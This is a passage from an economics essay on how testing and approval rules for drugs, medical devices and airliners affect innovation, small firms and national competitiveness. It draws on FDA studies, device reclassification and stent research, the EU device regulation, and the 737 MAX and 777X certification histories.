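These figures may understate how much regulation favoured large firms. Carpenter and colleagues could study only drugs that companies submitted, and a small company that runs out of money during trials never submits its drug.

### Drugs that reached other countries first

Stricter rules at home also changed where American companies launched their products. Of the 57 American discoveries that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62, 38 had reached the US market in an earlier year. Only eight of the 28 that went on sale in Britain in 1972–74 had done so. Another six reached the United States later, and twelve were not yet available there when Grabowski and Vernon compiled the figures, although some of the twelve may just have needed more time.

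This delay became known as the drug lag. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that useful medicines often reached American patients later than British ones. The lag was much longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics, perhaps because it's easier to prove that an antibiotic works.

Companies also moved research abroad. Fifteen large American companies had tested virtually all their new compounds first in the United States before 1966, but by 1974 they tested about half of them first in other countries. The law also prohibited exports of drugs that the FDA had not approved, so a company that wanted to launch a drug in Britain before the FDA approved it had to make it in a foreign factory. This was easier for large companies. The eight leading innovators of 1967–71 each had factories in at least eight foreign countries, while a company with no foreign operations had to find a partner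 and share the profits.

These shifts make the effect on national competitiveness harder to judge. Large American companies could avoid part of the delay by moving work overseas, which protected the companies but took some research and manufacturing out of the country. Even so, Grabowski and Vernon report that American firms' share of British drug sales fell after 1962, as we would expect if testing at home made them slower than foreign rivals.

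### Paying for faster review

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees toward the cost of FDA reviews, and the agency committed to target times for finishing them. The fees let the agency hire reviewers without waiting for Congress to raise its budget.

Approval times became shorter. Carpenter and colleagues (2004) saw little evidence that this had made the FDA less committed to safety, but their judgement was about the agency's priorities. To find out whether faster reviews harmed patients, researchers would need to compare how often drugs approved before and after the change caused serious injuries or had to be withdrawn.

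Faster review did not clearly help small companies catch up. An earlier study by Mary Olson found that larger firms' advantage had disappeared in the 1990s, but Carpenter and colleagues, who included drugs that the FDA had not approved, found that the advantage was almost the same before and after 1992. The fees also sped up only the FDA's review, not the clinical trials, which had traditionally taken more than half of the time a drug needed to reach the market.

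*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2022) examines two later episodes in which the FDA lowered barriers. After Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and made approval easier, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. Cheaper generics reduce the reward for inventing new drugs, but Mulligan estimates that the benefits of competition outweighed this. He also finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had very large benefits for health and the wider economy.

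Neither episode is a close test of the 1962 amendments. A generic drug copies a medicine that has already passed its trials, so relaxing the rules for generics carries less risk than relaxing them for a new chemical. A pandemic makes each month of delay unusually harmful. Mulligan also raises a more general risk, that patients who can't get an approved drug may turn to unproven treatments outside the FDA's control. A delay meant to protect them can then expose them to something worse.

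### How American companies came to lead

American companies became the world's leading developers of new medicines under strict approval rules, so such rules do not necessarily ruin a country's industry. The FDA gives the 1962 amendments some of the credit. It says that having to run controlled trials led many companies to set up rigorous research programmes for the first time, and that the public came to trust medicines more. This resembles the theory that a trusted test can increase sales, but the FDA is assessing its own work. American companies had also been highly inventive before 1962, introducing over 50 new chemical entities a year at the end of the 1950s.

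The amendments probably slowed American drug development more than they hurt the country's competitive position, because foreign companies had to meet the same rules to sell in the United States. For many years the FDA generally refused to accept foreign trials as proof, which gave companies a reason to do research in the United States, although its strictness also pushed some of their testing abroad. Other countries then adopted similar rules. Britain's lighter rules lasted only nine years after the amendments, so American companies did not spend decades competing against rivals that faced much easier tests at home.

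The United States also had advantages unrelated to drug approval, and the most important may have been the size of its market. In Peltzman's equation, a 1% increase in prescriptions raised the number of drugs that companies wanted to develop by more than ten times as much as a 1% increase in spending on doctors. A company can spread the cost of a trial over many more patients in a large market, and an American company knew that market best.

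The lack of price controls also helped American drug companies. Kefauver had wanted such controls, but Congress dropped that part of his bill. From 1961, the British government could negotiate the price of any patented drug with large sales. American companies could therefore earn more from each successful drug and had more money to pay for trials. They also benefited from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, which spent heavily on basic science that companies could turn into products.

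All these advantages coincided with strict approval, so the industry's success doesn't prove that strict approval caused it. American companies might have done even better under lighter rules. But the history shows that a country can require demanding tests for decades and still lead the world, at least when it has a large market that foreign companies can enter only by passing the same tests.

### The position in 2026

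That lead is now under pressure from China, as clinical trials in the United States continue to lose ground to trials there, according to *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026). In July 2026 the US health department responded with Operation Trialblazer, a plan to modernise the rules for early research, help more patients take part and make better use of data. Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of a company that uses AI in clinical trials, welcomed the plan but noted that companies often design their trials badly, which faster regulation can't fix.

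The competition with China is more about where companies test drugs than whether the FDA must approve them. A drug from a Chinese laboratory still needs FDA approval before anyone can sell it in the United States. A country can therefore lose early research to a place with faster trials while keeping the same standard for everything sold at home. *5 pharma policy fights to watch in the next Congress* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the Congress elected in November 2026 could expand government negotiation of drug prices, so prices may change as well.

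The FDA has had trouble keeping staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering from a mass departure in 2025, with effects on the companies that depend on it. In December 2026 the White House again named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026).

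Attempts to speed up drug review have depended heavily on who runs the FDA. Former commissioner Marty Makary created vouchers that gave faster review to selected drugs that served national priorities. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers but has issued none since Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026) says in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency has quietly shelved the program, while the health department maintains that it continues. A company that planned its launch around a voucher now can't be sure of getting one.

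In October the FDA also announced a new framework for reviewing rare disease drugs. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought it could make predicting which drugs the agency will approve less of a "guessing game" for investors.

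## Medical devices under stricter and looser testing

Studies of drug approval mostly compare countries or periods, so it's hard to separate the law's effect from other differences between them. Medical devices offer closer comparisons. The FDA has moved some types of device to lighter rules while keeping similar types under the existing ones. Until recently, the European Union also let companies sell high-risk devices after much smaller trials than the United States required, so researchers can follow the same product under both systems.

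### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976, after a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield injured several thousand women. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk.

| Class | Example | Usual requirement before sale | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Tongue depressor | Register the company's facilities; about 90% of types need no review | 41% |
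| II | Infusion pump | Show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one | 56% |
| III | Pacemaker | Prove safety and effectiveness to the FDA, generally with clinical trials | About 2% |

Class II and Class III devices are both subject to approval regulation, but Class III devices require much more evidence. Laboratory tests and perhaps a small clinical study are often enough for a Class II device, whereas a Class III device may need a trial with thousands of patients. In a 2010 survey that Rogers cites, companies put the average cost of meeting the FDA's requirements at about $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. Most of the 204 companies surveyed were at an early stage, so the averages may not apply to established firms.

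A markedly new device normally starts in Class III because the FDA doesn't yet know its risks. As evidence builds up, the agency can move the whole device type to a lower class.

### Looser rules for established devices

Rogers measured how testing requirements affect innovation by comparing reclassified device types with types that stayed in their class and estimating how far the two groups diverged afterwards. If patent filings for a reclassified device rose by 15 a year while filings for similar devices rose by 3, he would attribute the other 12 to the change in rules.

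This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same path without the rule change. Rogers therefore used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified only years later. He found no sign that the groups were diverging before the rules changed. For moves from Class III to Class II, he also excluded changes that a company had requested, since companies might time such requests to suit their own products.

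The timing of the FDA's decisions often depended little on new technology. The agency took about ten years to announce lighter rules for daily-wear soft contact lenses, largely because the key evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Extended-wear lenses stayed in Class III, which makes them a natural comparison for daily-wear lenses.

After the FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by 140–315%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The new patents also received more citations from later patents and higher valuations from investors. Entry by firms submitting their first device rose by 600%, from about one new firm per device type every 14 years to one every two years. The percentage is so high partly because few firms had been entering.

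Some of the new submissions were probably for existing products, including devices on sale in Europe. Submissions rose almost immediately, but patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that companies also began new research.

Inexperienced firms responded most, as we would expect if delay and fixed costs had been holding them back. Rogers grouped firms by how much time they had already spent waiting for FDA decisions. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter and about 50% among the most experienced. To check whether the inexperienced firms were subsidiaries of large companies, he looked at 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was.

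Moving from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. Entry by new firms, measured by patents, rose by 72%. Total patenting also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. He reports a 32% fall in the prices of outpatient procedures that use these devices, which he attributes to greater competition. The size of that fall is uncertain because he used a language model to match devices with procedures, and the estimate was less than half as large when he used human experts' matches instead.

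### Injuries after the rules changed

Rogers found fewer injuries after testing was loosened for devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than expected from the comparison devices, and deaths seem to have fallen too.

The results for moves from Class III to Class II are less reassuring. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per device type, from a starting rate of one every four years. The rise was statistically significant in the preferred comparison and about as large, though not significant, in the other two. It could have happened because more patients were using the devices, without each device becoming more dangerous, but Rogers had usage data for too few of these devices to check. Given these estimates, he is too confident in concluding that severe adverse events did not increase.

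He attributes the improvement among Class I devices largely to lawsuits. In the 1990s, FDA clearance often protected the maker of a Class II device from injury claims. A company whose device moved to Class I lost that protection, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large firms, which fits the theory that liability works best on companies with enough money to pay damages.

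A later change helps separate the effect of lawsuits from that of testing. In 2015 the FDA stopped requiring review for more than 200 Class II device types. Most of the makers could already be sued. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers found no significant change in serious injuries, so ending the review had no measurable effect on safety where patients could already sue.

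The age of the technology also seems to matter. When a device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, so a test can reveal a lot. Decades later, manufacturers and regulators know the common faults and have written standards to prevent them. Rogers measured how the share of serious events among all reported problems changed after each reclassification. The share tended to rise for younger device types and fall for older ones. The dividing age was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

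These ages are rough guides at best. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age was only marginally significant for moves to Class II, and he could not distinguish it from zero for moves to Class I. For moves to Class II, patenting also increased most among younger device types, so lighter rules may increase innovation most where they are riskiest.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Brookings Institution economist Fiedler questioned the safety results because the FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, around the time that many device types moved to Class I. The latest estimate is a fall of 1.77 hospitalisations a year, but the reclassified devices had averaged only 0.14 a year beforehand. The estimate therefore mostly reflects reports rising more for the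 comparison devices than for the reclassified ones.

Rogers responds that serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell. Recalls of the reclassified devices dropped by about half relative to similar devices, though the difference appeared only about seven years after the change. These checks make it less likely that the improvement comes only from how problems were reported, but its size remains doubtful.

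Fiedler also thought that the findings on moves from Class III to Class II probably wouldn't apply to other Class III devices, because the devices the FDA chose to move had very different characteristics from the rest. Rogers similarly accepts that his estimates concern lower-risk devices within each class and improvements to established technology, not radically new products. Fiedler thought Rogers's estimates also leave the overall benefit to society unclear, partly because it's hard to account for research costs and changes in device quality. But he accepted that reclassification can greatly increase patenting and market entry.

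### The cost of going first

New kinds of device, which Rogers's study doesn't cover, face an additional delay. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA spent 34% longer in the approval process than the next company, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that the delay costs the pioneer more than 7% of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Earlier research had found a slight advantage for pioneers in drugs.

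The time the FDA needs to understand new technology doesn't seem to explain the delay. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which uses electrical pulses to correct dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models in new administrative categories. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study, found that the first models in those categories also waited longer, even though the FDA already knew how defibrillators worked. Once Stern accounted for whether a device was in a new category, the novelty of its technology didn't help explain the wait any further.

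The important factor seems to be whether the FDA has settled what an application should contain. Drug companies know they will normally have to run three phases of trials, while device companies can offer many kinds of evidence and may learn only during the review that the FDA wants something else. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that helps shrink enlarged hearts. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

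Stern studied nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published guidelines after approving several products. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. The sample is small, but the reduction is nearly as large as the pioneer's extra delay. The guidelines often came too late for the companies that needed them most. The FDA published its guidelines for drug-coated stents in 2008, for example, six years after the first application and after approving four products.

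Small firms are less likely to be the first to enter a new device market. Among makers of cardiovascular devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition. Such firms may avoid new markets for other reasons, including the cost of research, so the gap doesn't measure how many the FDA's delays deterred. Still, it suggests that unclear requirements may weaken small firms' domestic position as well as slow the introduction of new products.

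### Why doctors use tested stents more

Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, and reached a more favourable view of strict testing. They used monthly records from 2004 to 2013 covering 372 American and 416 European hospitals. The FDA generally required large randomised trials of a stent's safety and effectiveness. In Europe, a company could choose a private certifier, called a notified body, to check the stent's safety and performance, and a smaller trial was usually enough.

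On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe 10 months earlier, or 17 months earlier if they were the more advanced, drug-coated kind. In a typical month, about half of the stents that European doctors used were not yet available in the United States.

But European doctors had less evidence about how well the stents worked. Among stents with published trial results, the typical one had been through trials with 1,313 patients before an American launch, compared with 280 before a European launch. The American trials took about nine months longer, mainly because companies needed time to recruit the extra patients.

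Companies often sold a stent in Europe while its American trial was still running, so Grennan and Town could see how European doctors responded as results came out. Average use of the stents undergoing American trials grew about 2.7-fold over their first two years in Europe, relative to the number of patients who received no stent. Use of the other stents grew about 1.6-fold. Use of the stents undergoing trials also became much less erratic, as we would expect if doctors were becoming surer of their quality.

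The difference between those two increases is not statistically significant at the 5% level, but other evidence also suggests that doctors were learning from the trials. The CoStar stent looked promising in small early studies, then proved less effective than existing stents in its American trial, and its European market share collapsed. Grennan and Town found no comparable pattern for the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which face similar rules in the United States and Europe.

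A trial can increase sales even if the product performs no better than doctors expected. Leaving aside price and the needs of particular patients, a doctor in Grennan and Town's model values a stent at

Q − (ρ/2)σ²

where Q is the stent's expected quality, σ² measures the uncertainty about that quality, and ρ measures how much the doctor dislikes risk. If a trial confirms the doctor's estimate, Q stays the same but σ² falls, so the stent becomes more attractive. Unlike the owner of a used car, the manufacturer doesn't need to know the product's quality in advance for this to work. It learns from the trial too.

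This effect could be large for the whole market. The model predicts that without any testing, only 12.5% of patients examined for narrowed heart arteries would receive a stent. Europe's existing tests raise that to 24%. Six more months of American-style trials raise it to 26.4%, and 30 more months to 30.3%. Extra testing brings diminishing gains, while each extra month delays access and costs the company about $1.6 million.

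Grennan and Town estimated that trials at least 16–17 months longer than Europe then required would have struck the best balance, raising the benefit to European patients by about 5–7%. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Longer trials would have kept some stents off the market, but generally the worse-than-average ones first. Peltzman's study of drugs had reached the opposite conclusion about requiring proof of effectiveness.

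Europe already received part of the benefit of stricter testing because its doctors could use the American results. If the United States had reduced its testing to Europe's level, the total benefit to European patients and manufacturers would have fallen by 6.4%, according to the model. Accounting for the American results cuts the possible gain from stricter European rules by more than half. A country with light testing can therefore get products early and still learn from tests that another country requires.

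### How the findings fit together

The cases for lighter and stricter rules rest on different products and tests. The first stents had reached the American market only in 1994, and newer models still differed considerably in how well they worked. Large trials revealed differences that doctors had not learned about from ordinary use. A Class II review mostly checks whether a device is equivalent to an older one, so dropping that review loses much less information.

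Grennan and Town's model supports this explanation. In it, longer trials would have brought almost no benefit if stents had varied only half as much in quality. That case is similar to that of the mature devices in Rogers's study, whose risks manufacturers and regulators already understood well.

The studies also leave out different effects. Grennan and Town took the existing stents as given, so their model doesn't count inventions that companies never attempted because of the testing rules. Rogers found that lighter rules greatly increased inventive activity for some established devices. If the same is true of stents, the best trial length is probably shorter than the model's estimate. Rogers did not measure how much useful information doctors lost when companies no longer had to run trials.

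A long wait also doesn't guarantee thorough testing. Unlike extra months spent recruiting patients, months spent working out what the FDA wants may produce very little evidence. Stern's results suggest that a regulator can save companies much of that time by publishing its criteria, without lowering its standards.

Better monitoring after sale could replace some testing before it. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing about stent quality from ordinary use, perhaps because nobody systematically linked each stent to its patients' results. If such data were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, then in their model Europe would need no trials beyond its existing ones, and the total benefit would be up to 18% higher. Real monitoring would cost money and lack random assignment of patients, though it might detect rare problems that a trial would miss.

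### Europe's stricter rules

In 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation and a companion law on diagnostic tests. The Medical Device Regulation requires more clinical evidence than before. Grennan and Town wrote in LSE Business Review that the new clinical requirements were a step in the right direction, at least judging by stents, but they warned against assuming the same of other products.

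Getting a certificate under these laws has been slow. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports median times from application to certificate of about 19–22 months for medical devices and 17–19 months for diagnostic tests. The rules have also put more pressure on the notified bodies' capacity, so some of that time probably goes on queues and paperwork. The benefits Grennan and Town found in longer trials don't justify that kind of delay.

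Device companies, many of them American, used to launch high-risk products in Europe well before they did in the United States. Surveys now show manufacturers moving first approvals and launches out of the EU, as we would expect when testing there becomes relatively more burdensome, so European patients may wait longer for new devices. As with American drugs after 1962, the effect on Europe's competitive position is less clear, because foreign companies need the same certificates to sell in the EU and European companies can also launch abroad.

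The European Commission's own evaluation found that certification was too complex and costly, that member states applied the rules inconsistently, and that the rules had harmed competitiveness and patient care. Azamatov and colleagues cite an economic model that gives some idea of how companies respond to the time they have to earn money from a product. In the model, three extra years of patent-like protection for Class III devices would increase development effort aimed at the EU by about 13% if Europe were the only market. With the American market included, the increase would be 5.6%, perhaps because American sales already justify much of the research.

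In December 2025 the Commission proposed simpler procedures, legal time limits, and faster routes for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. A separate regulation, published in May 2026, limits how long each stage of certification can take, starting on 25 February 2027. Devices that contain AI will also have to meet EU AI Act requirements, which the EU has postponed until August 2028.

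It's too early to tell whether these corrections will bring launches back to Europe. The new time limits could shorten queues without reducing the evidence companies must provide, but they could also push notified bodies to examine devices less carefully. The 2026 regulation will require those bodies to publish how long their assessments take and what they cost, so researchers will be able to measure the delays more directly.

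## Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Europe leaves much of the checking of medical devices to private certifiers. Aviation regulators go further and let a manufacturer's own employees do most of it. The best-known test of that arrangement is the 737 MAX, which Boeing developed in a race with Airbus and which crashed twice within five months. The evidence on aviation comes mostly from case studies and interviews, so it's weaker on cause and effect than the device studies. Researchers have no comparison group of similar airliners that were not affected by a rule change.

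### How an airliner is certified

The main approval is the type certificate, which covers an aircraft's design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the standards for safety, noise and emissions. This typically takes several years, according to *Aircraft Certification* (2022), a comparison of American and European procedures by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

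The manufacturer first describes the design and proposes which standards apply to it. It then agrees with the FAA on how to show that the design meets each standard, for instance by calculation, laboratory test or test flight. If a feature is so new that no standard covers it, the FAA writes a special one. The manufacturer's engineers run the tests, and an authorised person decides whether the results for each item are good enough. The FAA then reviews the whole package.

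A separate production certificate allows the company to build copies of the design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it can fly passengers. To sell the aircraft abroad, the company also needs approval from the importing country's regulator, which usually reviews the home regulator's work instead of starting again, a process called validation.

A company that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on the changes. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Amended certificates favour established manufacturers, since a newcomer has no old design to modify. They also give those manufacturers a reason to update old aircraft instead of designing new ones.

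US law makes the FAA responsible for deciding whether a design complies, but allows it to delegate the decisions. For airliners, it has typically left 90% or more of them to a group of the manufacturer's employees, because it doesn't have enough staff to do all the work itself. Delegation also reduces the risk that a project will have to wait. FAA officials told GAO that manufacturers with this authority have more control over their schedules than companies whose projects the agency manages directly. As with drug companies familiar to the FDA, the benefit goes mainly to established firms.

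### How Europe's system differs

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on manufacturers, but it supervises more of what they do. The table shows the main differences in 2022. GAO took its account of the European system from EASA and Airbus and did not check it independently.

| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether each item complies | The FAA, which delegates most decisions | The manufacturer, under EASA's supervision |
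| May engineers approve systems they helped design? | Yes, though Boeing says its engineers don't | No |
| Regulator's final review | Checks that the package is complete and looks at high-risk items, but doesn't usually re-examine the engineering | Re-examines the engineering behind a sample of high-risk items |
| What the regulator audits | The manufacturer's certification work | Certification work and the design process |
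| Who pays the regulator | Taxpayers | Manufacturers, through fees |

The FAA doesn't audit the design process, so it depends heavily on what a manufacturer chooses to tell it. American engineers who do the FAA's checks may also spend part of their time designing aircraft, under the same managers and deadlines as their colleagues.

American and European technical standards are similar. Comparisons by the two agencies found 48 American requirements that Europe lacked and 63 European requirements that the United States lacked. For example, an aircraft's tail must survive a collision with an eight-pound bird under the American rules and a four-pound bird under the European ones. Boeing and Airbus both told GAO that they design to whichever standard is stricter. A company that sells worldwide therefore gains little from a lenient standard at home, although it may gain from lenient checks on whether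 it meets the standard.

GAO could not say which system produces safer aircraft. Europe's regulator also accepted the 737 MAX before the crashes, so its closer supervision of European manufacturers did not help it catch a fault that the FAA had missed.

### The race with the A320neo

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an updated version of its best-selling airliner with much more fuel-efficient engines. In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. A congressional investigation later found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo, according to a summary reproduced in Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. This pressure led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA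 in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

The new engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it left MCAS out of their manuals. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

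The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "grossly insufficient oversight" and blames regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of records to work from.

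Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee thought this made matters worse, because it meant that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be deadly. The FAA's leniency ended up costing Boeing a great deal, although Stigler's theory implies that a captured regulator should benefit the industry.

### Two crashes and a grounding

In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, false readings from the sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention that cutting the power had solved the problem. The following day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while a different crew tried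 to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

In March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people.

Maintenance and crew reporting failed along with certification. The Lion Air sensor came from a Florida repair shop whose licence the FAA later revoked, and a fuller report from the crew of the earlier flight might have saved the later one. But a design that compared both sensors would have been much less vulnerable to a single bad reading, and certification is supposed to catch that kind of weakness.

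China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the United States did. The American grounding lasted 20 months, until November 2020. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. Boeing delivered 806 airliners in 2018, slightly more than Airbus's 800, but 380 in 2019, when Airbus delivered 863.

Light oversight may have brought the MAX to market sooner, but the crashes cost Boeing far more than a better sensor arrangement and simulator training would have. The MAX shows that delegation can fail badly, but a single case can't show how often that happens. The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer.

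### The 2020 reform law

Less than four weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that directed the FAA to delegate more work to manufacturers. The agency had to hand over every task that a manufacturer's approved manual covered, unless safety and the public interest required a limit.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 repealed that instruction. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical feature of an airliner, it must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, such as how quickly a pilot will respond to a warning. The FAA also proposed rules to protect the employees who do its checks from pressure by their managers. In 2022 it said it would use independent experts more often to look for dangerous features that a project's own reviewers might have missed.

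The FAA kept its system of delegation. It took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of poor production quality. It returned part of that right in September 2025, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality looked comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing take over issuing them.

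This is unusually direct evidence on delegation, because the same factories switched back and forth between inspection by Boeing's staff and inspection by the FAA's. It suggests that a manufacturer's staff can do routine inspections as well as the regulator's staff can. But Boeing knew that the FAA was watching closely, and checking whether an aircraft matches an approved design is easier than judging whether the design is safe.

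### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

Boeing had planned to deliver the smallest version of the MAX, the MAX 7, in 2019 and the largest, the MAX 10, in 2020. The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after "almost a decade of extensive review" (FAA, 2026), and the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Deliveries should begin in 2027, according to *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10* (Vasile, 2026).

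Some of the delay came from closer review. The FAA carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on the MAX 7's flight controls, warnings and safety analyses, and asked for further tests and design changes. For the MAX 10, Boeing developed a better system for detecting false sensor readings and tested it, along with several other changes, in a certification programme of nearly 1,000 flights. Existing MAX aircraft must have similar protection by October 2029, so the benefits extend beyond the two new models.

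Boeing's engineering also caused part of the delay. The system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat and weaken the structure around them. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) says the company discovered the problem itself. Boeing then had to redesign the system, test it and get it approved. A laxer regulator might have let the aircraft enter service sooner, but with a known hazard.

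Uncertainty about what the FAA wanted also seems to have hurt Boeing. Mike Sinnett, a senior Boeing executive, said in July 2026 that certainty mattered more than speed, and that the path to approval had been less clear two years earlier. Stern found something similar with medical devices, where approval became much faster once the FDA explained what an application should contain.

The MAX 10 matters commercially because it is Boeing's main competitor to the A321neo (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Its 1,555 orders make up over 30% of outstanding orders for the MAX. Airlines were therefore willing to wait for it, or at least had few alternatives, since Airbus had a long waiting list too. The wait postponed a lot of Boeing's revenue, but the size of the order book suggests that Boeing permanently lost only some of the sales.

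After a door panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the FAA limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month, and it raised the limit only in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). The lost output resulted from poor work in the factory, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of what design certification costs.

### The 777X

The most expensive delay has been to the 777X, a large long-distance aircraft that Boeing originally expected to deliver in 2020. In October 2025 the company moved the first delivery to 2027 and recorded a charge of almost $5 billion, bringing the total to about $15 billion (Hallam, 2025, *Struggling Boeing files huge Q3 losses on 777X delays*). The charge includes compensation for customers. Airbus has meanwhile gained ground with its rival A350.

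The 777X programme was still falling behind schedule in 2026. By July it had completed half of its planned certification tests. In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that some tests might move into 2027, according to the German report *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026).

The $15 billion cannot all be attributed to stricter certification, because engineering problems also delayed the 777X. Engine problems delayed the first flight until January 2020, after the original schedule had already become unrealistic. In 2021 the FAA refused to begin an important stage of flight testing, partly because a test aircraft had pitched without a command from its pilots. This was formally a regulatory delay, but it happened because the aircraft wasn't ready. Boeing paused test flights in 2024 after finding a failed part in the structure that attaches the engine to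 the wing. KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* reports that in 2026 the engine's manufacturer, GE Aerospace, had to redesign a seal that wore out sooner than expected, but did not expect this to postpone deliveries.

When Boeing recorded a $6.5 billion charge in January 2021, it cited tougher certification requirements, weak demand during the pandemic and talks with customers about delivery dates. No public figures divide the $15 billion in losses among these causes. The 2020 law and the scrutiny that followed the crashes probably account for a substantial part of the delay, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

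These losses didn't drive customers away from Boeing as a whole. In October 2026, the company reported a record $745 billion in outstanding orders and a quarterly net loss of $116 million, down from $5.3 billion a year earlier. A company with only one large rival can survive delays that would ruin a firm with more competitors.

### A trusted regulator as an export asset

American manufacturers need foreign regulators to accept the FAA's judgement. The European Union, Canada, China, Japan and Brazil bought an average of $50 billion a year in American aviation products from 2019 to 2021. Their regulators can approve a product after a limited review if they trust the FAA, but can ask for more data and take longer if they don't.

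The 737 MAX crashes seem to have hurt even American companies that had nothing to do with the MAX, because foreign regulators came to trust the FAA less. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024) reports that 12 of the 14 manufacturers and trade groups interviewed said the crashes had reduced that trust. Foreign regulators had previously accepted the FAA's findings, but now they asked more questions, especially about cockpit controls and how pilots would react in an emergency. FAA officials had noticed the same change.

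Slow validation can be expensive. One company told the auditors that a foreign regulator had approved its aircraft 15 months after the FAA did, which delayed deliveries and led to financial penalties. The company blamed staff turnover and disagreements about the rules, so the case doesn't show what lost trust costs.

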